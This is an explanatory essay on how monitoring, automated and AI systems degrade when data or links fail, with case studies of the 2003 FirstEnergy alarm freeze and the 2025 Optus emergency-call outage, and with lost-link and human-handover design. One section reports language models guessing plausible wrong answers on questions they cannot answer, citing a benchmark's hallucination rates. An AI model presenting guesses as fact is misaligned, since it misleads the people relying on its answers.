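### How an estimate decays without data

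A system that detects that its data has stopped can still estimate the missing values for a while. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value from a model and then corrects the prediction with a measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the measurement doesn't arrive, the filter keeps its prediction and increases the uncertainty it reports. That uncertainty is a useful trigger for a degraded mode because it measures how much the missing data matters, not just how long it has been missing.

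How quickly the estimate loses accuracy depends on the process being estimated. If a wildfire's burned area grows by a factor of 1.25 every ten minutes, an error of 4 hectares in the estimated area becomes 5 hectares after ten minutes and 37 after a hundred, even if the model of the fire is perfect.

In 2004 Bruno Sinopoli and co-authors worked out how many measurements a filter can lose before its expected error grows without limit. For a process with one variable, each step without data multiplies the squared error by a². If a measurement arrives with probability γ and reduces the error to a small, roughly fixed size, each step multiplies the old squared error by (1 − γ)a² on average. The expected squared error stays bounded only if this factor is below 1, which means γ > 1 − 1/a². For the fire, 1/a² is 0.64, so more than 36% of the measurements have to arrive.

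*Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) explains why there is a single threshold. Discarding measurements from a better link can imitate a worse one, so losing more measurements can never improve the estimate. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) extends the calculation to a broad class of systems with many variables.

*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold depends on how one measures error. The average size of the error, without squaring, stays bounded if more than 1 − 1/a of the measurements arrive, which is only 20% for the fire. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) shows that the filter's uncertainty settles into a stable probability distribution at any arrival rate above zero, though below the threshold for squared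 error that distribution has no finite average.

A filter below the threshold usually works well but occasionally produces very large errors. If 30% of measurements arrive, the newest measurement received is at most one step old about half the time. But about one step in 1,250 comes after at least 20 misses in a row, when an error present at the start of the run has grown 87-fold. Squaring the errors gives these rare cases much more weight, which is reasonable if the estimate determines which road an evacuation uses.

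This calculation also fails when losses come in bursts. On the bursty link above, the expected squared error still has no limit, even though 90% of measurements arrive, far more than the required 36%. This is because each gap has a 70% chance of continuing, and 0.7 × 1.5625 is about 1.09, which is more than 1. An operator can't tell from the percentage of messages delivered alone whether the estimate is safe to use.

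### FirstEnergy's alarms, August 2003

The filter increases its uncertainty only if it detects that data is missing. Control room staff at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, did not know that they were missing data. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the company's alarm software stalled that afternoon while processing an alarm. The last valid alarm had come in at 14:14. New data piled up until it overflowed the memory set aside for it.

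The rest of the control system mostly kept working, collecting valid measurements and sending accurate data to neighbouring companies. But operators can't watch thousands of values at once, so they relied on alarms to know where to look. Alarms are silent both when the grid is healthy and when the alarm system has failed.

The company's backup server made little difference. When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program transferred automatically to the backup but remained stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. Pens on the paper charts in the control room drew flat lines at the last valid value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

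Both servers automatically paged the company's IT staff when they failed, but the IT staff did not tell the control room. At 15:08 the IT staff finished restarting the main server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed it, but the alarm program, though running, was still frozen. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. An operator told them about the problem at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

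By then FirstEnergy had lost three high-voltage lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three had touched overgrown trees, the first while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Other companies had phoned with warnings. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. The blackout that began shortly after 16:00 affected an area with about 50 million people.

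FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarms, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that one is possible. A simple version sends a test alarm through the software every minute and sounds a separate buzzer if the test alarm doesn't come out at the other end. This would have caught the frozen program that the restart diagnostics passed as healthy, without anyone having to understand the bug, which The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) places in four million lines of code.

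A buzzer signalling that the alarms had failed would have given the operators about 50 minutes' warning before the first of the three lines failed. They would still have had to search the screens by hand, and the trees near the lines would still have been too tall. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, does not count the alarm failure as a cause and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. That seems right about responsibility, but a warning would at least have given the operators a reason to believe the callers.

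### Optus's emergency calls, September 2025

A network can look healthy while its most important service is failing. This happened on 18 September 2025 at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, whose board then commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott. TelSoc's *News and Events* carries a detailed account by the trade newsletter CommsDay.

Shortly after midnight, engineers at Optus's contractor Nokia isolated a gateway in South Australia to prepare for a firewall upgrade. Six earlier upgrades of the same type had not involved isolation. An Optus engineer chose it this time as a precaution, but nobody diverted the traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then switched to other gateways, but most calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, did not switch. Over almost 14 hours, 605 people tried to reach Triple Zero through the affected equipment. 84 got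 through by another Optus route and 66 on a rival network, but the other 455 (75%) could not connect. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* links the outage to two deaths.

Optus tracked Triple Zero calls only as a national total. Telstra, which answers all these calls, handles about 32,000 a day and told a Senate inquiry that the missing ones were hidden by normal daily variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. At that rate, Telstra would expect nearly 18,700 calls in 14 hours. The 455 missing callers were 2.4% of that, or somewhat more because fewer people call at night. A count of only Optus's emergency calls in the affected areas would have shown three out of four failing.

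Critical Comms' *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure* reported that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said no alarms had shown that emergency calls were failing. This is narrowly consistent with the review, which found that more general alerts had sounded at both Optus and Nokia soon after the upgrade began. Nokia's staff thought their alerts were a side effect of the upgrade. Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained its alerts, but nobody investigated further. A later check showed that call failure rates were rising, but the engineers missed this.

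Customers noticed the problem before Optus did. From 10:13 that morning, five of them reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and escalated none of the reports. Optus made test calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 13:31. At 14:20 it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

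Schott blames a lack of care and discipline in following procedure, and calls it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because they were doing maintenance. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a software reliability blog, objects that the engineers followed the procedure exactly as written, and that the problem was the choice of procedure, which three reviewers had approved. It adds that alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous, and that Schott's review does not examine why ignoring them made sense at the time.

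The blog better explains why the staff dismissed the alerts, since most alarms during an upgrade are presumably harmless. But Schott is right that maintenance is also when a real fault is most likely. A test call to Triple Zero from an affected state would have shown at half past midnight whether the fault was real. But Australian rules require phone companies to minimise calls that aren't genuine, so a routine automatic test would preferably end before it reached a human operator.

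A short timeout may have made the outage worse. Optus's network gave phones 10 seconds to connect an emergency call before they tried something else, whereas other Australian networks allow 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had cut its limit from 600 seconds to make phones retry faster, because some Google phones couldn't reconnect after a failed emergency call. But in laboratory tests, even successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds to find another route. According to the review, the short limit may have made phones less likely to reach a rival network. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

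In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to carry emergency calls. The court has not yet ruled.

### When a learned model is out of its depth

Software trained on examples can fail in a situation unlike any it was trained on, even when its link, power and data are all in order. Designers would like the model's confidence to drop in such situations, so that the drop can trigger a degraded mode or a handover.

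Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its own answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose software sorts emergency calls by urgency and reports 90% confidence on 1,000 of them. If it is calibrated, about 900 of those answers are correct.

This is an average, which can hide a failing group, as Optus's national total did. If the model is right on 92% of 950 calls from native speakers and 52% of 50 calls from people with a strong accent, it gets 900 of the 1,000 calls right and passes the test, despite being wrong on almost half the calls in the second group. Calibration also applies only to the kind of data engineers measured it on. In a flood, callers describe things that were rare in the training data, and a model can be wrong far more often while its reported confidence stays at 90%.

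Out-of-distribution tests address this more directly by measuring how far an input lies from the training data and flagging those that lie too far away. They have the same trade-off as the heartbeat. Suppose a test catches 90% of unusual calls and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one call in 1,000 is unusual, the test flags 9 of the 10 unusual calls in every 10,000, along with about 500 ordinary ones. Staff who find that 98% of flags are false will probably stop reading them. In a disaster where half of the 10,000 calls are unusual, nearly all the flags are correct, but staff have 4,750 of them to read and the test still misses 500 unusual calls.

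A model can handle some unusual inputs correctly, and it can also receive false data that looks familiar. Yesterday's river level, for example, looks exactly like training data, so neither kind of test would flag it. A learned model therefore still needs the time stamp.

### Language models that guess

Language models can also make a failed data source harder to detect. A model that lacks a requested fact may decline to answer, or it may produce a plausible answer, such as a wrong address that reads as fluently as a correct one.

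*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this habit by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. One measure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

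The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Two models could each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have very different rates. With a rate of 59%, a model would give 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, so more than a quarter of its answers would be false. With a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers and decline about 38 questions. An emergency service would nearly always prefer the model that declines more often, provided somebody is free to look up the missing answers.

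The range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers can at least partly change how often models guess. But the test measures recall of general knowledge, and a dispatch assistant would more often lack a fact because a data feed had failed. A model that declines to guess an obscure date may still fail to report that the caller's location is missing.

Ordinary code can handle that case before the model is involved. If the location field is empty or its time stamp is more than a minute old, the software can display "location unknown" and block the request for a crew proposal. This protects only against gaps the designers anticipated. For example, if a dispatcher asks whether a bridge is still passable and no data feed covers bridges, the software has no empty field to check.

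## Stopping, retreating or carrying on while cut off from operators

When a remote machine detects that it has lost its connection to its operators (lost link), its software needs a rule for what to do until contact returns. Designers mostly choose to have the machine stop, retreat or carry on.

| Behaviour | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A place where stopping is acceptable | The machine blocks others or stays in harm's way |
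| Hold (hover or circle) | Energy and clear space | The battery runs out while it waits |
| Return | A known position, a clear route and enough energy | The route is no longer clear |
| Finish the last approved task | Instructions that still apply | The reason for the task has gone |
| Act on local judgement | Good sensors and software | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Small drones often work through several of these responses in sequence. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software that regulators can certify, describes a drone that flies to a preset rally point after three seconds without a heartbeat signal. It circles there and tries to get five seconds of unbroken contact. If that fails, it returns to its launch site. After losing contact three times, it returns even if it regains contact, because the link is evidently unreliable.

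How well this works depends on how the link fails. With one heartbeat a second and 10% of them lost at random, the three-miss rule in the previous section gives a false alarm about every 18 minutes, so the drone would abandon its mission at the third, after roughly 55 minutes. If the same proportion is lost in bursts, the third false alarm comes in under three and a half minutes, not counting time at the rally point, so the drone would hardly search anything.

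The response also has to depend on what else has failed. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) describes a city drone that hovers during a brief loss of outside services and returns to base if it loses communication permanently. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it picks a spot and lands. As a last resort, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

A drone needs enough energy to return to base, as well as a way to navigate there. At 15 metres a second, it covers 4 kilometres in about four and a half minutes in still air. Against a 10-metre-a-second headwind, the same trip takes more than 13 minutes, so a battery reserve that seemed ample at take-off may be too small for the return in a storm.

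### The least dangerous state within reach

For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, stress that this condition may still be unacceptably risky. On a motorway with no shoulder, for example, even the least dangerous state available to a car is dangerous.

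The risk of stopping depends on where and how the car stops. A car that stops in a lay-by is a nuisance, but one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. Stalled robotaxis obstructed traffic during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. A following driver may also hit the car as it brakes. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds travels 21 metres before braking, so a driver following 15 metres behind will hit the car if both vehicles brake equally hard. Brettin and colleagues simulated this kind of straight-line braking on an urban road, with various reaction times and braking forces, and concluded that it was unsafe as a response to a lost link.

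How a robot should respond to losing contact also depends on its task. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a robot that is carrying a person or holding something hot may have to set the load down, back away or brace itself against something rather than freeze, so its balance and braking have to keep working without the network.

A remote operator can guide a vehicle into a place where it has no good way to stop if the link fails. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks its software wasn't designed for and asks a remote operator to guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the software is outside the conditions in which it can drive. The car might hit a worker or brake hard in front of a lorry. The researchers propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal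 risk condition by itself, using a system dedicated to that purpose. This seems right for emergencies, when nobody can promise a reliable link.

### The case for stopping

Stopping or holding is the usual default, and the argument for it is short.

1. A machine that does nothing harms nobody.
2. Other people can predict what it will do.
3. Contact will return before the waiting becomes costly.

If all three premises hold, nobody needs to trust the machine's judgement, and engineers have only one simple behaviour to verify. A warehouse robot that stops during a brief radio fault probably satisfies all three.

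The blocked ambulance and the hot load show that stopping is not always harmless, but exceptions alone are not enough to reject it as the default. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites a proposal to judge stopping by how often vehicles do it, how risky the places are where they end up, and how quickly somebody resolves each case. A crisis can worsen all three at once, because more vehicles lose their links, smoke or floodwater makes the stopping places more dangerous, and the people who would clear the vehicles are busy. A fleet's good record in ordinary weeks is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a blackout.

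Predictability is the most appealing part of the argument, and aviation researchers have tested it. A large drone can't stop in the air, so when it loses its link to its operator, it flies a programmed route while air traffic controllers move other aircraft out of its way. The route helps only if the controllers know it. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which controllers handled drones that had lost their links. The controllers received each drone's route one or four minutes after the drone signalled the loss, and the drone left its original course two or four minutes after that.

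With only two minutes' notice, controllers often hadn't entered the new route before the drone turned. Thompson and colleagues recommended giving controllers the route within two minutes and keeping the drone on course for at least four minutes afterwards, or longer if controllers get no help from automation. These delays use a lot of airspace. A 2020 proposal to the UN's aviation body would let a drone that is not near an airport wait four minutes before declaring its link lost. Adding those four minutes to the recommended six gives ten, in which a small cargo plane flying at 160 knots covers 49 kilometres.

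A predictable route can still take an aircraft through busy airspace. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues simulated uncrewed cargo planes flying to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas among about 4,700 real flights recorded one morning. Under the standard procedure, a plane that loses its link flies to the last point controllers cleared it to, then goes to the start of the published approach and lands. For planes arriving from the south-east, this route passed directly over Dallas Fort Worth, one of the world's busiest airports.

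On that route, the typical drone following the standard rule came too close to six other aircraft, meaning within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. It came too close to five if it continued on its original flight plan, and to three if it took a detour, chosen in advance, around the busy area. The recorded aircraft couldn't react, so these numbers measure how many planes somebody would have had to move rather than how many would have crashed.

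Real drones behave less predictably than simulated ones when they lose their link. According to the FAA notice to controllers *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), some drones automatically transmitted code 7400 when this happened, while others still used 7600, the code for a radio failure. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes a US Navy helicopter drone that flew on by itself for 30 minutes after a software fault cut it off from its pilots. The paper also lists the automatic return-home setting as the most common cause of small drones flying away, but this comes from a search of online discussions, which is weak evidence.

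Kröger and Brettin list radio dead spots among the reasons for an emergency stop, but a car that stops in one cannot leave and has to wait for contact to return. Driving back 50 metres to where the signal last worked might restore contact at once, whereas waiting could last until somebody arrives.

Rules on restarting can also keep a vehicle stranded. European rules let an automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, a person on board or a remote operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. An international standard from 2024 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. Remote operators also need a stable radio connection to assess the scene, which the car may have lost. In Switzerland, if the automation can't move the car, only a driver on site may do so. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification of how a stranded vehicle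 should get moving again.

In 2011, Japanese engineers sent a tracked robot called Quince into the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. They controlled it through a cable because thick concrete blocked radio signals. On 20 October, they permanently lost contact with Quince when the cable connection failed on the third floor of the unit 2 reactor building, as the robot was on its way down from the fifth. Radiation made it too dangerous for people to fetch the robot, so it stayed there.

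Quince hurt nobody by stopping, but the plant lost a robot that could climb its stairs and measure radiation where workers couldn't go. An automatic return might not have saved it, because the robot would have had to find its way down steep, narrow stairs, possibly with a damaged cable tangled behind it.

### The case for carrying on

Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, use the example of a port to argue for giving software more authority when it is cut off from its operators. The software schedules ships and cargo under remote supervision, and a network failure cuts it off from its supervisors while several container ships are approaching. If it pauses docking, ships queue and burn fuel. If it keeps to the old schedule, it won't account for worsening weather or an emergency on a ship. Software with more authority could reorder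 the berths and reroute ships until its supervisors return.

Carrying on while cut off from operators is better than waiting only if delay would do real harm, the software can judge the situation well enough alone, and people can take back control afterwards.

Waiting does fairly little harm at the port, since most ships can anchor and a queue mainly costs money. Suppose four ships are waiting at $2,000 an hour each, and the worst likely berthing mistake costs $1 million. A three-hour outage then costs $24,000, so acting is cheaper only if the chance of that mistake is below 2.4%. For a 15-minute outage, the chance would have to be below 0.2%. The calculation is completely different for the ship with an emergency, because someone may die if it waits.

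Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. One reasonable approach is to have the machine wait at first, then give it more authority as the outage goes on. But its information about distant conditions gets older meanwhile, so any extra authority should cover only decisions it can base on its own sensors. For example, a port crane's sensors can detect whether the berth in front of it is empty, but not whether a storm has changed course.

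Robotics competitions provide some evidence on judgement. In June 2015, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, with tasks inspired by the Fukushima nuclear accident, such as opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Once a robot was inside the mock building, its operators had a continuous link of only 9,600 bits a second, which would have taken 83 seconds to transmit a 100-kilobyte picture. A second, much faster link carried data from the robot in one-second bursts, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds.

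Operators couldn't steer every joint over such a link, so on many teams the operator identified an object, such as the valve, and the robot's software planned the arm movements. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, finished all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Many other robots fell, and nearly all of them needed people to pick them up. The event showed that a robot can do useful work through short blackouts if a person still chooses the next step. It didn't test hours of isolation, and the teams had rehearsed most of the tasks.

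In the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots, each with one human supervisor, searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors. The robots regularly explored alone beyond radio range. A find counted only if its location reached the base before time ran out, so the robots had to drop radio relays or come back into range to report. The top two teams each scored 23 out of a possible 40, which is impressive for robots working largely alone underground, although they still missed more than two objects in five.

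These robots were searching for objects, and a wrong report lost them a point rather than killing someone. Choosing which ship gets the last safe berth needs more than good navigation. The storm that cut the port's link may also have created conditions that were absent from the software's training, so the system could have the most authority in conditions where its judgement has been tested least.

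Jacobsen and colleagues argue that control should return to people gradually rather than all at once. The software should signal when it takes over, prepare people to re-engage when contact returns, and keep a log they can query. If it rerouted a ship without a weather report, for example, it should flag that decision so that an operator can confirm or change it.

The flags matter because reviewing every decision takes too long. If the software made one decision a minute for three hours, an operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need 90 minutes to catch up, while new decisions kept arriving. If the software flagged only the most doubtful tenth, the review would take nine minutes. But this relies on software that can identify its doubtful decisions, and learned models are often bad at that. Jacobsen and colleagues offer their proposal as a direction for research and report no trial of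 it.

### Authority prepared in advance

Many designs specify in advance what a machine may do alone, so that it doesn't have to either stop completely or act with full autonomy. One method is an action envelope, a list of actions that people approve before any outage. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes this for data centres, where a simulation normally checks each change before the control system makes it. If the simulation is unavailable, the system must postpone any change that would increase power use, move computing work or alter network routes, but it may make other changes.

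An envelope of permitted actions for a search drone might allow it to photograph roofs and avoid obstacles, but not to drop supplies or enter a new area. The drone doesn't need to understand why dropping supplies near a crowd is dangerous. The weakness is that somebody has to predict which actions will stay harmless, and a rule against moving anything isn't harmless if the building is flooding.

An older version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, after losing contact, they wouldn't select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 version excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't set lost-link rules for rescue drones.

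Permissions can also expire at a time set in advance, which works even if the link is down and operators cannot send a command to withdraw them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends setting explicit limits on the age of data and the lifetime of commands, and disabling any ability whose authorisation is out of date. Cruzes adds that a change in conditions should cancel an approval early, because the action that passed the check may no longer be safe.

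The expiry time has to leave the system enough time to finish safely. Suppose a drone may search a valley until 15:20 because a rescue helicopter is due at 15:30. If the drone is 3 kilometres from the edge of the valley and flies at 10 metres a second, it needs five minutes to leave, so it has to turn back by 15:15. Similarly, a robot whose permission to lift a beam expires during the lift still needs permission to put the beam down.

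A system's permissions should be harder to regain than to lose. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, argues that a machine's authority should shrink immediately when the evidence supporting it weakens, and be restored only deliberately. The dispatch centre follows a similar rule when it waits for ten minutes of unbroken service before returning to a higher mode.

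Groups of machines have an extra difficulty, because each can make a sensible choice that conflicts with the others'. Cruzes proposes that they keep to the last plan that worked for all of them. If three drones have agreed on separate areas and then lose contact with each other, each stays in its own area, even if it detects smoke in a neighbouring one. They won't collide, but none of them will follow a fire that crosses a boundary. That is probably a good trade for a short outage, but the plan will match the emergency less closely the longer the outage lasts.

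### Two dispatch centres and one ambulance

When emergency centres can't communicate with each other, which computer scientists call a partition, people and their software face the same problem. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, that a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition. Consistency means the centres act as if they shared a single up-to-date list. Availability means every working centre gives every request a proper answer, rather than an error or an endless wait.

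For example, two centres, North and South, might share one remaining free ambulance when the link between them fails, and then a call reaches North. North's screens look the same whether or not South has just sent the ambulance out, so any rule North follows gives the same answer in both cases. If the rule is to send, North will sometimes promise an ambulance that South has already used, and if it is to refuse, the ambulance will sometimes stand idle while a patient waits. South is in the same position, so if both have a call, they may both try to send the last ambulance or both refuse to.

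Promising one ambulance to two addresses is worse than sending two crews to one address. The second patient waits for a vehicle that isn't coming, when a relative could have driven them to hospital or the centre could have asked another county for help.

Centres can avoid the conflict by dividing their ambulances before an outage. Two centres sharing ten ambulances might control five each. This split wastes capacity when demand is uneven. If North gets seven urgent calls and South gets one, two of North's patients wait while four of South's ambulances stand idle.

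An expiring permission makes the division more flexible. North might control the last ambulance until 14:10 and need South's agreement to extend that time. If the link fails at 14:03, North can still assign the ambulance for seven minutes. South takes over at 14:11, because the extra minute covers any difference between their clocks. But if South has lost power and isn't just cut off, no working centre may assign the ambulance after 14:10, and North still can't tell which has happened.

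When two centres assign the same ambulance to different jobs, the crew can often resolve the conflict because they know whether they already have a patient. If both centres can still reach them by radio, the crew accept one job and refuse the other. A centre that waits for the crew's reply before telling a caller that help is coming will rarely promise an ambulance that doesn't come. If it can't reach the crew, it has to tell the caller that no ambulance is confirmed and look for help elsewhere.

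## Handing control to a human operator

A machine that can still reach a person can hand over the job instead of stopping, retreating or carrying on alone. The handover is complete only when the person is actually in control, so sounding an alarm and switching off the automation are not enough.

### Five steps

Suppose software assigns ambulance crews using a live feed of their positions. A handover might begin when the feed hasn't updated for 60 seconds. The software alerts a dispatcher to take over, for example with a tone and a message. It then shows the dispatcher the waiting calls, the crews already out, any information that may be out of date, and the assignment it was about to make. The dispatcher accepts by pressing a button that stops the software from assigning crews. Finally, the system confirms that the dispatcher is in control, for instance by checking that the most urgent call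 gets a crew within two minutes. If it doesn't, the system alerts a supervisor.

If the software stops assigning crews as soon as the alert sounds, and the dispatcher is out of the room, nobody assigns them. Continuing until the dispatcher accepts control usually does less harm, even though the software uses slightly outdated positions for a little longer.

The summary of the current situation has to be short. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to retain information that no longer matters, which can overwhelm operators with outdated detail. For example, a dispatcher taking over needs to know which three calls are waiting and which two positions are doubtful more than they need a log of the day's assignments.

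Pressing the button is only weak evidence that the operator has control. Bainbridge (1983) similarly notes in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, that operators who are required to keep a log so that they stay attentive can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A better check is whether the operator has done part of the job correctly.

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), an international technical specification, defines terms for these steps. A control point is any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement). The new controller can be a person or another outside agent, so the specification also covers one machine passing control to another.

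ISO/IEC requires a controllable system to represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that can't receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state", and one listed cause is an interruption in communication. A drone that has lost its communication link is therefore out of control in this sense, even if it is flying home as planned.

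Under the specification, engagement "can" include a confirmation but doesn't have to. A transfer may therefore count as finished once the person has the controls, even if they don't understand what is happening. From this and related standards, Sharma and Pursiainen draw the stricter conclusion that greater autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

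### When a handover is worth its cost

A handover makes sense when the machine's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the transfer:

L(machine) > L(person) + C

Expected loss is the average harm from errors, and C is the added harm from delay and confusion during the handover. In this illustrative example, the machine's expected loss with complete data is 8 points, a person's is 12, and C is 5. Handing over would bring the total loss to 17 points, so the machine should keep control. If missing data raises the machine's loss to 30, a handover saves 13 points. If missing data raises it only to 15, the machine should still keep control, because a person's errors would do 3 points less harm but the handover would add 5.

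This assumes that the missing data worsens only the machine's decisions. If the dispatcher needs the same crew positions, the dispatcher's loss might rise from 12 to 28, and handing over would then lead to a loss of 33 points. Keeping the machine in control would be slightly better, with a loss of 30, though a simpler degraded mode might be better than either.

The rule also depends on the assumption that every handover works. Suppose a fraction q of them fail, and each failure loses 100 points because nobody is effectively in control. The expected loss from attempting a handover is then 5 + 12(1 − q) + 100q, which is below 30 only if q is less than about 15%. Even a designer who can't estimate the other numbers well can ask whether more than one handover in seven is likely to fail.

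### Time available and time required

Before a nuclear plant can rely on its operators to act by hand, American regulators require the time available to exceed the time required by a margin. The time available runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. The time required covers noticing the fault, diagnosing it, choosing a response and carrying it out.

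Bainbridge argues that a failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Manual shutdown is suitable where operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. For failures in between, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic.

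To apply the test to dispatch, suppose a centre has to send a crew within four minutes of a life-threatening call, and the position feed freezes just as a call arrives. The software takes a minute to detect this, leaving 180 seconds. The dispatcher takes 20 seconds to notice the alert and 40 to work out which data is missing. Asking five free crews for their positions by radio takes 100 seconds, and choosing and sending one takes 15. The handover takes 175 seconds in total, so it passes the test with five seconds to spare.

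But 175 seconds is only an average. If the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, the dispatcher will be late in 45% of cases. The table shows how much two changes would help.

| Change | Time available | Average time required | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 s | 175 s | 45% |
| Software detects the fault in 20 seconds | 220 s | 175 s | 13% |
| Screen keeps the last known positions, so the dispatcher radios only two crews | 180 s | 115 s | 5% |
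| Both | 220 s | 115 s | 0.4% |

Keeping the old positions on the screen helps more than faster detection, and it doesn't cause extra false alarms. But the positions need a clear label showing their age, or the dispatcher may mistake them for live ones.

Much of the experimental evidence on takeover times comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control from automation. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the car gave them only a visual request or none at all. Age had no consistent effect.

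Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread. Suppose a distraction doubles the average from 3 seconds to 6 and the standard deviation from 1 second to 2. A driver two standard deviations slower than average then needs 10 seconds rather than 5. This matters because the meta-analysis used average times, whereas collisions come from the unusually slow drivers, as *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out. The meta-analysis also measured how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

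Liang (2025) notes that drivers with more time to take over generally do so later but perform better. A fast takeover may therefore mean only that the driver grabbed the wheel before looking at the road properly, and a system that rewards speed could make handovers worse.

UN rules for automated lane keeping give a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, except in an emergency. Ten seconds may be more than an attentive driver needs, but in a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Some of them would presumably have responded faster if they had seen a hazard.

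### What "a person can take over" assumes

Engineers often list human takeover as a fallback, as if it were a single component. It depends on at least six premises.

1. The system can reach the person.
2. The person notices the alert.
3. The person understands the situation.
4. The person has the skill to do the job.
5. There is enough time.
6. The person has working controls and data.

Handover can fail because an outage cuts the link to the operator. It can also fail when a building's networks all work, as in 2003, when FirstEnergy's servers paged the IT staff but nobody told the control room. An operator who is already handling another machine's emergency isn't really available either.

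Failures are hard to notice because most automation works most of the time. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water tank springs a leak, a controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet further, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the inlet is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge argues that designers shouldn't aim for graceful degradation in computers, because a gradual decline is difficult to monitor, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

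This is a serious objection to unannounced gradual decline, but a weaker one to a system that degrades in a few defined modes and announces each change. The tank controller could sound an alarm when the inlet is open much further than usual for the current demand, while it still has some capacity left.

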